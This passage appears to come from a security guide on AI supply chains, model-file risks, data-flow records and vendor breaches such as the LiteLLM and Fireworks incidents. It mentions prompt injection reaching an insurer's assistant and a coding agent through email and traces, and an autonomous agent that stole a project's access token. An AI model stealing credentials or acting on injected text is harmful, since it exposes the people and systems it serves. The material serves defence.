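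Someone can also use a dataset to attack the computer that processes it, without affecting any model. The intrusion at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, began with a malicious dataset.

### Model files that run code

Loading a model's weights can run harmful code in some file formats, even though the weights themselves are only numbers. Python's pickle format, long used for PyTorch model files, contains instructions for rebuilding an object in memory. These instructions can call functions by name, including ones that run system commands, so anyone who loads the file may be running a program written by whoever made it. That program could copy the developer's cloud keys and then load a working model, so that nothing seems wrong.

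Safetensors is a safer format because it has no instruction for calling a function. Each file has a short header that gives the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights, followed by raw numbers that the loader copies into memory. An attacker would need to exploit a bug in the loader itself to run code.

Converting a model to the safetensors format does not change its weights, so a backdoored model stays backdoored. Some models also come with their own Python code, which the loading software will run if the developer allows it, whatever the format of the weights. When loading files in the older pickle format, recent versions of PyTorch permit only a short list of functions by default, but a developer can turn that check off.

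Scanners read a pickle file's instructions without running them and look for calls to dangerous functions. They can miss a dangerous function that isn't on their list, or a harmless-looking one that calls a dangerous one. A scanner may also fail on a damaged or oddly compressed file that the loader will still start to process. Because the loader follows the instructions in order, a malicious call near the beginning can run before the loader reports an error. These scans can't find a backdoor in the weights, because it consists only of numbers and contains no instructions to detect.

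If the invented insurer has to use a pickle file from a stranger, it should open the file on an isolated machine, with no credentials for malware to steal and no network access for sending data out. It can convert the weights to safetensors there, keep only the new file and erase the machine. An uneventful run would not prove that the original file was clean, because malicious code can be written to activate only on a certain date or when a network is available.

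### The attack on LiteLLM

Most of the code in an AI system comes from libraries that other people maintain, and those libraries depend on further libraries. LiteLLM is an open-source Python library that lets an application call models from many providers through one interface. Companies also run it as a gateway for their model traffic, so it often runs where valuable keys are stored. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the public index from which Python developers install packages.

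The attack began with Trivy, a tool made by Aqua Security that scans software for known flaws. According to SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw stole a privileged access token from Trivy's project in late February. Aqua replaced its credentials, but not all at once, and some access remained. On 19 March a criminal group known as TeamPCP used that access to publish a malicious version of Trivy.

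LiteLLM's build pipeline, the automated system that tests and publishes its code, ran Trivy as a safety check. LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, name three weaknesses that let the attackers in:

- The pipeline did not fix which version of Trivy to use.
- Every step of the pipeline shared one environment, so the scanner could read secrets meant for other steps.
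- Those secrets included long-lived passwords for publishing new versions of LiteLLM.

The attackers then appear to have uploaded their packages to PyPI, bypassing the pipeline. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), the original disclosure, noted that version 1.82.8 had no matching release in LiteLLM's code repository.

Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC and ran its malicious code only when an application loaded LiteLLM's gateway module. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later and included a file that ran whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the code looked for environment variables, SSH keys (used to log in to servers), credentials for Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, access tokens for Kubernetes (software that runs programs across many machines), and database passwords. Environment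 variables often hold the API keys for language models. On a Kubernetes cluster, the code also tried to read every stored secret and install itself on every machine.

The attack was discovered because the attackers made a mistake. Their malicious file started a new Python process, which ran the file again and started another process, until the computer crashed. This happened to an engineer at FutureSearch, a company that makes AI research tools. The engineer had not deliberately installed LiteLLM, which came as a dependency of an MCP plugin in a code editor.

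Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM gives a figure of about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the time from upload to quarantine at 2 hours 32 minutes and the downloads at over 119,000. PyPI runs the index and took the packages down, so its longer figure deserves some weight. LiteLLM also tells users to check anything they installed up to 16:00 UTC that day. The download counts don't show how many victims there were, because one company's automated builds can download a package many times.

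The number of organisations affected is even less certain. CloudSEK's *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* uses evidence from more than 2,500 organisations but separates potential exposure from confirmed theft. The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* reports that the evidence consists of about 434,000 files that the attackers captured. Willing's (2026) *Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Companies in Largest AI Infrastructure Breach* describes the same 434,000 as build pipelines rather than files, which is a much bigger claim.

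Many of these organisations may never have installed the malicious LiteLLM. SOCRadar examined 2,188 of the records and found that 2,085 (95%) showed data collection before 24 March, when the malicious LiteLLM packages did not yet exist. The earliest record dates from 18 minutes after the malicious Trivy build. The total therefore roughly measures the whole campaign, most of which seems to have come through Trivy. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train AI models, did confirm an incident tied to LiteLLM. The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* reports that Mercor described itself as one of thousands of affected firms.

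### What each control proves

In March, users' exposure depended mainly on whether they had pinned LiteLLM, meaning they had told their installer to use one exact version. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend directly on LiteLLM, and 88% of them would have accepted a malicious version. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were safe because that image pins its dependencies. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of all LiteLLM installations fetched the latest version.

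Pinning software to a version number alone is weak protection, because the number doesn't identify the file's contents. In the Trivy attack, TeamPCP moved 76 of the 77 version labels on one of the project's components so that they pointed to malicious code. A cryptographic hash does identify the contents, because it is a short value computed from the file that changes if the file changes. PyPI recommends lock files, which record the exact version and hash of every package an application uses. But a hash doesn't help if an attacker can replace both the file and the hash published beside it, because the two will still match.

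A digital signature ties a file to whoever controls a particular key or account. A provenance record states which source code and build system produced the file. Either could have exposed the March packages if users had checked, because the attackers had stolen an upload password but did not control LiteLLM's normal release process. FutureSearch argued that the attack would have failed if LiteLLM had used PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which accepts uploads only from an approved build process and gives that process short-lived credentials.

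After the attack, LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishers, began signing its container images and started splitting its pipeline into isolated parts. On 21 October 2026 it was compromised again. LiteLLM (2026) disclosed that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0, which stole credentials and loaded tools for remotely controlling the victim's machine. The signing worked as designed, but a signature proves only where a file came from, not that it is safe. A valid signature from a compromised pipeline may even make users less suspicious.

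| Control | What it proves | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned version | You asked for a version you chose | That the file behind the number is unchanged or safe |
| Hash | The file is identical to the one you recorded | That the recorded file was safe |
| Signature | The holder of a certain key or account signed this file | That the signer was honest and nobody had hacked them |
| Provenance record | Which code and build system produced the file | That the code and build system were clean |
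| Isolated loading | Nothing about the file, but it limits the damage | That the file is safe to use elsewhere |

*Controls on data, models and packages from outside.*

Waiting would have helped in both attacks, because PyPI quarantined the March versions within hours and LiteLLM had withdrawn the October version by that evening. PyPI suggests a "dependency cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore any package published in, for example, the last three days. A cooldown also delays urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises combining it with a scanner that identifies them. It also relies on other people to install new versions first and notice problems.

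### A bill of materials for the classifier

When a package is reported to be malicious, a company needs to know quickly whether it uses that package. It can check a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. An AI bill of materials also lists the models, datasets and services.

Two official documents set out what a software bill of materials should contain. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) in July with partners from more than a dozen countries. It covers all software, including AI, and updates a 2021 list, adding fields such as each component's hash and licence, and the author's signature. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published further elements for AI systems in May, in seven groups: the document itself, the whole system, models, datasets,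 infrastructure, security and performance. Neither document creates a legal duty, but CISA notes that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to provide an SBOM.

| G7 group | Entry for the classifier |
|---|---|
| Metadata | Author: the insurer. Version 1.0.0, 2 November 2026. Generated after build. Signed. |
| System | Claims email classifier 2.1. Email text goes from the insurer to vendor C, and a category comes back. |
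| Model | Producers: the base model's publisher, and the insurer (fine-tuning). Format: safetensors. SHA-256 hash of weights: 9c41…e07b. Licence: Apache 2.0. |
| Datasets | (1) 60,000 claims emails, 2023–2025, labelled by staff; contain personal and medical data; hash recorded. (2) Base model's training data: unknown. |
| Infrastructure | Loading library, with version and hash. Vendor C's serving software: unknown, list requested. |
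| Security | Vendor C requires an API key and returns no confidence scores. Link to the base model publisher's list of known flaws. |
| Performance | Share of disguised fraudulent emails sorted wrongly in testing; monthly uptime. |

*A shortened bill of materials for the invented insurer's email classifier. All values are invented.*

A real entry would be a structured file that software can search, with every library listed separately. The insurer can use the two "unknown" values to see what it still has to ask vendor C and what it may never find out about the base model. Under both sets of guidance, authors should mark missing information instead of leaving it out.

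The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered making an AI system's level of autonomy a separate element in its minimum requirements for a bill of materials, but decided against it. A bill of materials for the insurer's claims assistant could therefore omit which actions the assistant may take without approval and still meet the minimum. The group also warns that a bill of materials does little unless it is connected to tools that check for known vulnerabilities.

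Even a complete list of the finished product's components can miss the route an attacker takes. Trivy was part of LiteLLM's build pipeline, not a component of LiteLLM, and FutureSearch's engineer got the malicious package through an editor plugin. The insurer would need similar lists for its build pipeline and its developers' machines, which often hold more valuable credentials than the classifier does.

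## How should an organisation document where an AI system's data goes?

An organisation needs a data-flow record for its AI system, which is a diagram and a table showing what data moves where, who controls it, what credential is used and how long the receiver keeps it. A bill of materials lists the system's parts but not where its data ends up. The data-flow record helps the security team find unneeded copies before an attack and helps investigators work out afterwards what the attacker could have read.

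### Drawing the diagram

| Element | Usual symbol | At the invented insurer |
|---|---|---|
| External party | Rectangle | Claimants; claims handlers; vendors A, B and C; the vendors' subcontractors |
| Process | Circle | Claims application; indexing program; mail-sorting program |
| Store | Two parallel lines | Mailbox; claim files; index; customer database; traces; evaluation dataset |
| Flow | Arrow | A passage of an email going from the index to the application |
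| Trust boundary | Dashed line | The edge between the insurer's network and vendor A |

*The five elements of a data-flow diagram.*

The easiest way to start is to follow one request from beginning to end. At the invented insurer, that means following a handler's question, the search of the index, the call to vendor A, any tool calls, the answer and the trace. The next step is to do the same for work outside live requests, such as training the classifier, testing the assistant and deleting old data. Configuration files and a few real traces are better evidence than the original design, because developers later add connections that the design doesn't show.

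The Secure Controls Framework, a catalogue of security controls, calls for diagrams that are detailed enough to assess the network's security, match the current architecture and include every flow of sensitive or regulated data. It does not specify how finely a diagram should divide the system into boxes. A workable rule is to split a box whenever its parts have different owners, credentials or retention periods.

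Trust boundaries usually run between companies or machines. In the hypothetical insurer's system, one also runs through the model's context, which contains both the insurer's system prompt and an email from a stranger. The model cannot reliably distinguish the two, so the diagram should mark everything the model produces after reading the email as untrusted, including its tool calls.

### One row for each flow

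Each arrow gets a row in the table, with fields for the type of data, its sensitivity, the sender, the receiver, the purpose, the credential, the location, the retention period, any use for training, and the owner. The credential field contains the credential's name and never its value. The owner is the person or team who must approve changes to the flow. If a vendor has not answered a question, "unknown" is a better entry than a guess, because somebody can follow up on an unknown.

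Some data flows are easy to miss because the data in them isn't obvious. A call to vendor A contains passages from claim files as well as a question. It may also contain the results of database queries, so vendor A may receive customer records even though it cannot open the database itself. Embeddings can sometimes be turned back into text, even though they look like meaningless numbers.

More copies of the data appear after the assistant answers. The trace contains the whole exchange. If a handler marks an answer as wrong, the feedback may include the conversation, which an engineer may then copy into an evaluation dataset and keep for years. The organisation should also check for agent memory. It should record that the example assistant saves nothing between conversations, so that someone notices if an update turns memory on.

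Vendors also pass data to their own subcontractors. Notion says that when a question requires a search of the customer's workspace, it turns the question into an embedding, searches a vector database (currently Turbopuffer), ranks the pages it finds and sends them to a language model. The company that runs the model may not be the one that built it. On most plans, the model provider may keep the data for up to 30 days. For enterprise customers, most models retain no data, and those that do are off by default. The embedding of a deleted page can remain for up to 60 days. A single entry of "Notion, 30 days" would omit most of these details. Notion's list of providers also changes, so a customer should record when it last checked the list.

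| No. | Data | Sensitivity | Sender | Receiver | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emails and attachments | High | Claimants | Claims mailbox | Receive claims |
| 2 | Email text; a category comes back | High | Mail-sorting program | Vendor C | Sort emails |
| 3 | Passages and embeddings of claim files and emails | High | Indexing program | Index | Make files searchable |
| 4 | Questions; answers come back | High | Claims handlers | Claims application | Handle claims |
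| 5 | Retrieved passages | High | Index | Claims application | Supply facts |
| 6 | Full context, with passages and tool outputs | High | Claims application | Vendor A | Get an answer |
| 7 | Answers and tool calls | High | Vendor A | Claims application | Answer or act |
| 8 | Customer records | Medium | Customer database | Claims application | Check cover |
| 9 | Replies | High | Claims application | Claimants, through the mailbox | Answer claimants |
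| 10 | Traces | High | Claims application | Vendor B | Monitor the assistant |
| 11 | Ratings and short comments | Medium | Claims application | Vendor B | Find bad answers |
| 12 | Selected traces | High | Vendor B | Evaluation dataset | Test new versions |
| 13 | Classifier weights | Medium | Insurer's training server | Vendor C | Run the classifier |
| 14 | Copies of row 6 | High | Vendor A | Its cloud host | Run the model |
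| 15 | Copies of rows 10 and 11 | High | Vendor B | Its storage company | Store traces |
| 16 | Copies of row 2, if any | High | Vendor C | Unknown | Unknown |

*The invented insurer's data-flow record, part 1: what moves. "High" means that health details may be present.*

| No. | Credential | Location | Retention | Used for training? | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None; anyone can send | Insurer | 7 years | Yes, the classifier | Claims |
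| 2 | API key C | Vendor C, EU | None | No | Claims IT |
| 3 | Index service account | Insurer | Until a day after the source's deletion | No | Claims IT |
| 4 | Staff sign-in | Insurer | End of conversation | No | Claims |
| 5 | Index service account | Insurer | End of conversation | No | Claims IT |
| 6 | API key A | Vendor A, EU | 30 days | No | Claims IT |
| 7 | API key A | Insurer | End of conversation | No | Claims IT |
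| 8 | Database service account | Insurer | End of conversation | No | Customer data |
| 9 | Mail token | Insurer; claimant's mail provider | 7 years; unknown | No | Claims |
| 10 | Upload key | Vendor B, US | 90 days | No | Security |
| 11 | Upload key | Vendor B, US | 90 days | No | Claims IT |
| 12 | Staff sign-in | Insurer | No limit set | No | Claims IT |
| 13 | Deployment account | Vendor C, EU | Until replaced | No | Claims IT |
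| 14 | Vendor A's own | EU | 30 days | No | Vendor management |
| 15 | Vendor B's own | US | 90 days | Unknown | Vendor management |
| 16 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Vendor management |

*The invented insurer's data-flow record, part 2: how each flow is controlled. All values are invented.*

The table already shows gaps for the insurer to address. Row 12 has no deletion date, and row 16 is mostly unknown. Row 13 uses a deployment account that the insurer needs only when it publishes a new classifier, so a list of credentials for live requests would omit it. A claimant's email can end up in at least five places: the mailbox, the index, vendor A, vendor B's traces and the evaluation dataset. If the insurer has to erase that email, deleting it from the mailbox removes only one copy.

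The rows also show where an attacker's text can end up. A malicious email that reaches the model's context through rows 1, 3, 5 and 6 also enters the traces and test cases through rows 10 and 12. An engineer who asks a coding agent to search the traces for bugs would therefore expose that agent to the same attack.

### How far a break-in would spread

Stolen data can include credentials that open other stores. An organisation can calculate how far a thief could get by drawing a directed graph, with each store as a point and an arrow from store *u* to store *v* if *u* contains a credential that opens *v*. The arrows can run against the flow of data. For example, the invented application sends traces to vendor B, but a credential in those traces opens a store at the insurer, so the arrow runs from vendor B back to the insurer.

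Let R₀ contain only the store where the break-in starts. Each round adds every store that the thief can now open:

Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ ∪ {v : a store in Rₖ contains a credential that opens v}

The calculation ends when a round adds nothing new.

If the application records its requests in full, including credentials, Vendor B's traces will contain API key A and the assistant's service credential. The application uses the service credential to identify itself to the insurer's sign-in service, which gives it access to the index, the customer database and the mailbox. A thief who can use the credential gets the same access, including to the copies of claim files in the index.

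- R₀ = {traces}
- R₁ = {traces, vendor A account, index of claim files, customer database, mailbox}
- R₂ = R₁, assuming the four new stores contain no further credentials

A breach at vendor B therefore reaches five stores, counting the vendor A account, which a thief would mainly use for free model calls. If the application removes secrets before it uploads a trace, all four arrows disappear and the breach reaches only one store. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* includes a control of this kind, AC-4(23), which calls for masking, redacting or otherwise changing information that must not be released. The insurer should remove the secrets on its own systems, because a filter at vendor B would act only after they had arrived.

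Reaching one store is still serious because the traces contain health details from claims. Removing secrets from new traces leaves them in the old ones, so the insurer would also have to replace both credentials. The result also depends on finding every arrow. Anyone who can read a mailbox that receives password-reset messages can open any account registered to its address, even if nobody has ever stored a password in it. But an arrow may disappear if a credential works only from the insurer's own network.

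Repeating the calculation from every store is worthwhile because the store with the most sensitive data may not be the most dangerous. The Dragos experiment showed that thieves look for credentials in this kind of material.

### Permitted and observed flows

Programmers choose most of the connections in ordinary software when they write it. An agent chooses its tool calls at run time, so nobody can list in advance which records it will look up or whom it will email. The *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, likewise treats an AI system's configuration as something that changes during operation.

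The record must therefore state which flows are permitted. For row 9, the invented insurer might permit only emails about one claim, sent to the address on that claim. For row 6, it might permit only the claims application to call vendor A.

An outbound proxy, a server that all outgoing connections must pass through, could enforce part of this by blocking the application from contacting any outside service except vendors A and B. It could not check whose details are in an email, so the application still has to do that before it runs the tool call. The attack on Notion's agent also used a permitted route, since the agent's search tool was supposed to contact the web.

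The next step is to compare the permitted flows with the logs. NSA's *Network and Environment Pillar*, which reproduces US defence guidance, describes this as reconciling observed traffic with authorised access, and recommends tagging traffic from programs where possible. If P is the set of permitted flows and O the set of observed ones, two differences matter:

- O − P contains flows that happened without permission. If the invented application contacts an unfamiliar server, data may be leaking, or a developer may have added a library that reports usage statistics. The insurer should block the connection while it finds out.
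- P − O contains permissions that nobody used. The insurer should remove them unless there is a reason for the gap. Row 13 may be idle for months between classifier updates.

A flow in both sets can still be an attack, for example when an assistant emails the intended claimant but includes another customer's details. The comparison therefore needs the application's records of tool calls as well as network logs.

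In NIST's draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) suggest sorting traffic into four groups: internal traffic from people, internal traffic from ordinary automated programs, internal traffic from AI tools, and external traffic. This works only if an AI tool has its own identity on the network, so the hypothetical insurer's application should not share an account with other programs. They also recommend watching traffic to sites that supply models and datasets, which may reveal a supply-chain attack. They acknowledge that external traffic is difficult to identify as human or automated. NIST was still reviewing comments on the draft after working sessions in April and May 2026, according to its *Cyber SI Profile*.

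Customers cannot observe data flows that start on a vendor's servers, as in the ShadowLeak attack. For rows 14 to 16, the invented insurer depends on what its vendors disclose.

### Finding AI use that nobody approved

An organisation may not know about every AI system its staff use. Someone at the hypothetical insurer might paste a claim file into a free chatbot, or connect a note-taking app to the claims mailbox. The record would omit these data flows until somebody discovered them.

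Network logs can reveal connections to known AI services. They miss staff who use their own phones on a mobile network, and they may not distinguish an employee's personal account from the company's account with the same service. The mail system's list of connected apps would show the note-taking app even if the app copied messages directly from a hosted mail service without using the office network.

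Expense claims and cloud bills can show paid use of AI. A language model enabled in the company's cloud account may be a colleague's experiment or a case of LLMjacking, so the security team should check which it is. Inventories of installed software should include browser extensions and editor plugins, since the FutureSearch engineer got the malicious LiteLLM package through one of those.

AI features inside approved products are probably the hardest to find, because the product may contact the same servers as before and leave nothing new in the logs. Megas and colleagues acknowledge that these features make inventories hard to keep current, especially in products from other companies. The invented insurer would have to read its vendors' release notes and ask the vendors directly.

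The insurer should also ask its staff, who can describe uses that do not appear in any log. They are more likely to answer honestly if they do not expect punishment. Closer monitoring has a drawback because, as NIST warns, data collected to spot unusual account use can reveal private information about individuals. Once the insurer finds an unapproved use, it needs to find out what data has already left. It can then approve the tool and add it to the record, offer a replacement or block it.

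### What the standards and the law require

NIST (2024) lists seven asset-management outcomes in its Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a voluntary guide to managing security risk. The data-flow record contributes to six of them. The seventh, ID.AM-01, concerns hardware and needs a separate inventory.

| Requirement | What it calls for | Matching part of the record |
|---|---|---|
| ID.AM-02 | Inventories of software, services and systems | Processes and stores |
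| ID.AM-03 | Representations of authorised network communication and of internal and external network data flows | Diagram; permitted flows |
| ID.AM-04 | Inventories of suppliers' services | Rows with a vendor as receiver |
| ID.AM-05 | Priorities based on classification, criticality, resources and impact | Sensitivity; reachability results |
| ID.AM-07 | Inventories of chosen types of data and their metadata | Data, sensitivity and location |
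| ID.AM-08 | Management of systems, hardware, software, services and data throughout their life cycles | Retention and owner |
| AC-4 | Enforcement of approved rules on where information may flow | Network rules and application checks |
| CA-3 | Approval, documentation and regular review of exchanges with other systems | Rows that cross between systems |
| CA-9 | Authorisation, documentation and review of connections inside a system | Rows between the system's own parts |

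*Requirements from NIST's framework (ID.AM) and its control catalogue (AC and CA).*

A diagram alone may not satisfy ID.AM-03. csf.tools' *DE.AE-1* shows that ID.AM-03 absorbed an older outcome, which called for a baseline of expected data flows. Cloudaware's *ID.AM-03* lists ways to meet the current outcome, including keeping baselines of data flows to third parties and documenting the network ports and protocols that authorised systems normally use.

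AC-4 concerns where information may travel rather than who may read it. CA-3 requires an agreement for each exchange, covering the interface, the security and privacy requirements, the controls, each side's responsibilities and the impact level of the data. An enhancement for subcontractors, CA-3(7), requires the organisation to identify exchanges further down the chain and stop them if it cannot verify the controls there. Row 16 in the invented insurer example would fail that requirement.

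CA-3 also covers separate systems within one organisation. If the insurer treats its customer database as a separate system, row 8 falls under CA-3, but the insurer doesn't need a formal agreement if the same official authorises both systems. The link between the application and the index falls under CA-9, which also requires the insurer to set conditions for ending the connection and to review whether the connection is still needed.

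Article 30 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is a legal duty. It requires a company that decides how to use personal data to keep a record of:

- its contact details and its purposes
- the categories of people, data and recipients
- transfers outside the EU
- where possible, deletion deadlines and a general description of security measures

Article 30 would require an extra column in the insurer's table for the categories of people, such as claimants and witnesses, but it does not require the names of credentials. Regulators can request the record, and a complete version would also help an attacker, so the insurer should keep the credential column in a separate, restricted copy.

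The EU is narrowing this duty. Le Monde Informatique's *RGPD* (2026) reported in November that the European Parliament had adopted the change. The agreed text in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus IV* (2026) exempts organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees, except for processing likely to pose a high risk to people. Roccia, in *A view from Brussels*, expects little practical effect, because companies must still assess the risk and many will want the record anyway. *Targeted modifications of the GDPR*, from the EU's board of data protection authorities (EDPB), also calls the record useful for meeting other duties, such as responding to people who exercise their data rights.

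The invented insurer probably could not use the exemption for its claims data, even with fewer than 1,000 employees. The agreed text keeps the duty for organisations whose core activities include processing health data and other special categories on a large scale, and handling many injury claims involves such processing.

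## How should connections to AI vendors be secured?

An interconnection is a standing link through which two organisations' systems exchange data or commands. A link to an AI vendor usually gives the vendor copies of the customer's data and may also give it credentials for the customer's systems. Someone who breaks into the vendor can get both. This happened in October 2026 to customers of Fireworks AI, which runs open-weight models for other companies.

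### The Fireworks breaches

Fireworks AI has more than 10,000 customers, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). On 6 October, Fireworks found that an intruder was using its internal credentials. In *Fireworks AI Breach*, David (2026) compares the public notices from Fireworks and its customers. Fireworks said in its first bulletin that the intruder had reached settings used in some customers' evaluation jobs, including API keys and tokens for other services. At that point Fireworks had no evidence that anyone had reached customers' models, datasets or inference traffic.

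In its second bulletin, on 9 November, Fireworks disclosed that the intruder had also obtained account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, datasets and incomplete model weights. It also disclosed a second intrusion. On 23 October attackers had broken into a cloud provider that hosted its research and development machines, and the next day they used that access to run their own program on those machines. A person familiar with the matter said in a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal that the breach included tens of thousands of files. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that Fireworks detected the second intrusion on the day it happened and saw no successful break-in to its customer-facing systems after 25 October.

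Uber had built a cloud environment for Fireworks AI. On 7 October an attacker signed in with Fireworks' valid credentials and read drivers' licence details there without triggering Uber's alerts, according to David's report on Uber's notice to the attorney general of Iowa. State filings count 7,870 people so far: 3,430 in South Carolina, 2,567 in Massachusetts and 1,873 in Rhode Island. The full number is higher because Uber also notified people in California and Illinois without giving a count, according to *Uber drivers’ licence data stolen in Fireworks AI hack* (Stan, 2026). Uber has found no misuse so far and is offering free credit monitoring, according to *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* (Bureau of AI, 2026).

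Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had given Fireworks a key to a storage bucket (a folder in the cloud). The bucket held traces of coding sessions, mostly from 2025, that Cursor's users had allowed it to use for training. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* describes what the attacker did with that key:

1. The attacker copied the traces and found a few working credentials in them.
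2. Those credentials opened some of Cursor's business tools, which contained archived source code, support emails and credentials that users had sent to the support team.
3. Another credential from this material let the attacker change files on the server that delivers extensions to Cursor's users.
4. On 29 October the attacker put a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension there. At most 5,000 users may have received it in about 11 hours.

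The extension tried to give the attacker permanent remote access to each computer. Cursor's *Security notice* says this step would have failed on most machines, partly because of errors in the malicious code. Cursor had made the bucket read-only, which stopped the attacker from changing the traces but did not protect the credentials inside them.

Notion used Fireworks to run open-weight models and to classify chats for Insights, a feature that shows customers how they use AI. Notion says that chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of its workspaces may have been exposed. The transcripts had no labels showing who wrote them and no results from tool calls. Still, the Nikken Group, a Japanese customer of Notion, found the names of people at its business partners in its transcripts, according to AiSeek's *Notion AI conversation records may have been viewed by a third party* (2026). *Notion Breach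 Fallout* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that Notion later also found API keys for other companies' services.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks finds an intruder using its internal credentials |
| 7 October | An attacker reads Uber's data |
| 9 October | Fireworks publishes its first bulletin and tells Uber, which cuts its data connections |
| 23–24 October | Attackers reach Fireworks' development machines through a cloud provider |
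| 29 October | Cursor finds and removes the malicious extension |
| 2 November | Fireworks first warns Notion, which believes that the attackers saw only synthetic test data |
| 3–4 November | Notion cuts the connection, then deletes its data at Fireworks |
| 6–8 November | Fireworks tells Notion that customer data may be involved, then confirms it |
| 9 November | Fireworks publishes its second bulletin; Notion starts telling customers |
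| 10 November | Uber files notices with US states |
| 13 November | Cursor publishes its full account |

*The Fireworks breaches, as David, AiSeek, 杨 and Cursor date them.*

Uber heard from Fireworks three days after Fireworks detected the intruder and two days after the theft. A warning on 6 October might have let Uber cut the connection in time, although Fireworks may not yet have known which customers were at risk. Uber filed with the states 32 days after it heard from Fireworks. Notion got its first warning nine days after the second intrusion, and its customers began to hear a week after that. Cursor says its own monitoring found the unauthorised activity, but it does not say when the attacker first used its key.

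Fireworks has not explained how the attacker first obtained its internal credentials. It is also unclear why an inference company needed access to driving licences. David points out that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three customers' incidents. The dates suggest that Uber's data was taken in the first intrusion, and AiSeek connects the theft of Notion's data to the second. Cursor's key could have been taken in either.

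The attackers' identity is also uncertain. Fireworks blames a group that sells stolen access to language models, a practice called LLMjacking, but Claims Journal reports that Fireworks tied the group only to the early October incident. Such a group would want API keys, but it is less clear why it would put a back door on programmers' computers, unless it hoped to find more keys there.

### Four similar breaches

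Attackers have used other vendors in similar ways. Mixpanel supplied OpenAI with website analytics, Braintrust sells tools for monitoring and evaluating AI models, and Drift is Salesloft's AI chat tool for sales teams. In the Vercel case, the customer was Vercel, which hosts websites and applications.

| Case | What the vendor or tool held | Route | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Tokens for customers' Salesforce and email accounts | Attackers stole the tokens and used them to read customers' data | Customers cancelled tokens and searched their own logs |
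| Mixpanel and OpenAI, November 2025 | Names, email addresses and browser details of people with OpenAI API accounts | Attackers tricked Mixpanel staff with text messages and exported a dataset | OpenAI removed Mixpanel, ended the relationship and began wider vendor reviews |
| Vercel, April 2026 | Access to a Vercel employee's Google account | Attackers broke into a small AI tool, took over the account and read customers' stored settings | Vercel warned customers, who replaced their keys |
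| Braintrust, May 2026 | Customers' API keys | Attackers got into a Braintrust account; the company was still investigating how | Braintrust locked the account and asked every customer to replace their keys |

*Breaches that reached companies through their vendors or tools.*

Mixpanel held data about OpenAI's users but no credentials for OpenAI's systems, and OpenAI found no evidence of effects outside Mixpanel's environment. The other three vendors or tools held credentials, so an attacker could use them to reach other companies.

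After a vendor is breached, a customer can rarely tell at first whether the attacker has taken its credentials. When Braintrust told all its customers to replace their keys, it had found only one affected customer, according to TechCrunch's *AI evaluation startup Braintrust confirms breach*. AI Stats, a Vercel customer, replaced its internal secrets within two days of Vercel's bulletin, although it had no evidence that anyone had reached its users' data, according to its *Security Notice* (2026).

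Elastic, a software company, received no notice that the Drift breach had affected it but investigated anyway. Its Salesforce data was safe, but the company found that a separate link between Drift and email had exposed one employee's account. A company that checks only its main connection to a vendor could miss a smaller one like this.

### Credentials for vendors

A list of vendor credentials should include both those the customer gives the vendor and those the vendor gives the customer. The invented insurer's list includes none of the first kind, because none of its vendors can sign in to its systems. Its application sends traces to vendor B, so vendor B never needs to fetch them. If the insurer had instead given vendor B a key to a folder of traces, it would have the same weakness as Cursor.

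The list should also include keys that the customer stores with the vendor for use with other services, such as those in Fireworks' evaluation jobs. Suppose vendor B offers to test the insurer's prompts automatically by running them on vendor A's model. Vendor B would need a key for vendor A. The insurer should create a separate key with a low spending cap for this. The insurer could then cancel that key after a breach at vendor B without stopping work on claims.

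Each credential should permit only one task. Vendor B's upload key lets the application add traces but not read them, so someone who steals the key cannot use it to download old conversations. A credential can also be limited to certain records. Uber's environment for Fireworks would have been a less valuable target if it had contained only the fields Fireworks needed.

An expiry date limits how long a stolen credential works. A key stolen at a random point in its lifetime has half that lifetime left on average, which is six months for a one-year key and 30 minutes for a one-hour token. Cursor's traces were mostly from 2025, so the credentials in them had probably been valid for many months.

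A program that uses one-hour tokens needs a way to get new ones without a stored password. Many cloud services support this through workload identity federation. The program's own cloud signs a statement identifying the program, and the other company's cloud checks the signature and issues a token. There is no long-lived key to steal, but an attacker who controls the program can keep requesting tokens. The attackers who ran their own program on Fireworks' development machines might have been able to do this if those machines had a federated identity.

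Network restrictions make a credential work only from certain addresses. For example, vendor A could accept the insurer's key only from the claims application's servers. After its breach, Cursor expanded such restrictions across its service providers "where possible", which suggests that some services do not support them. The restrictions also do not stop an attacker who is working from inside the permitted network.

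### Reviewing OAuth grants

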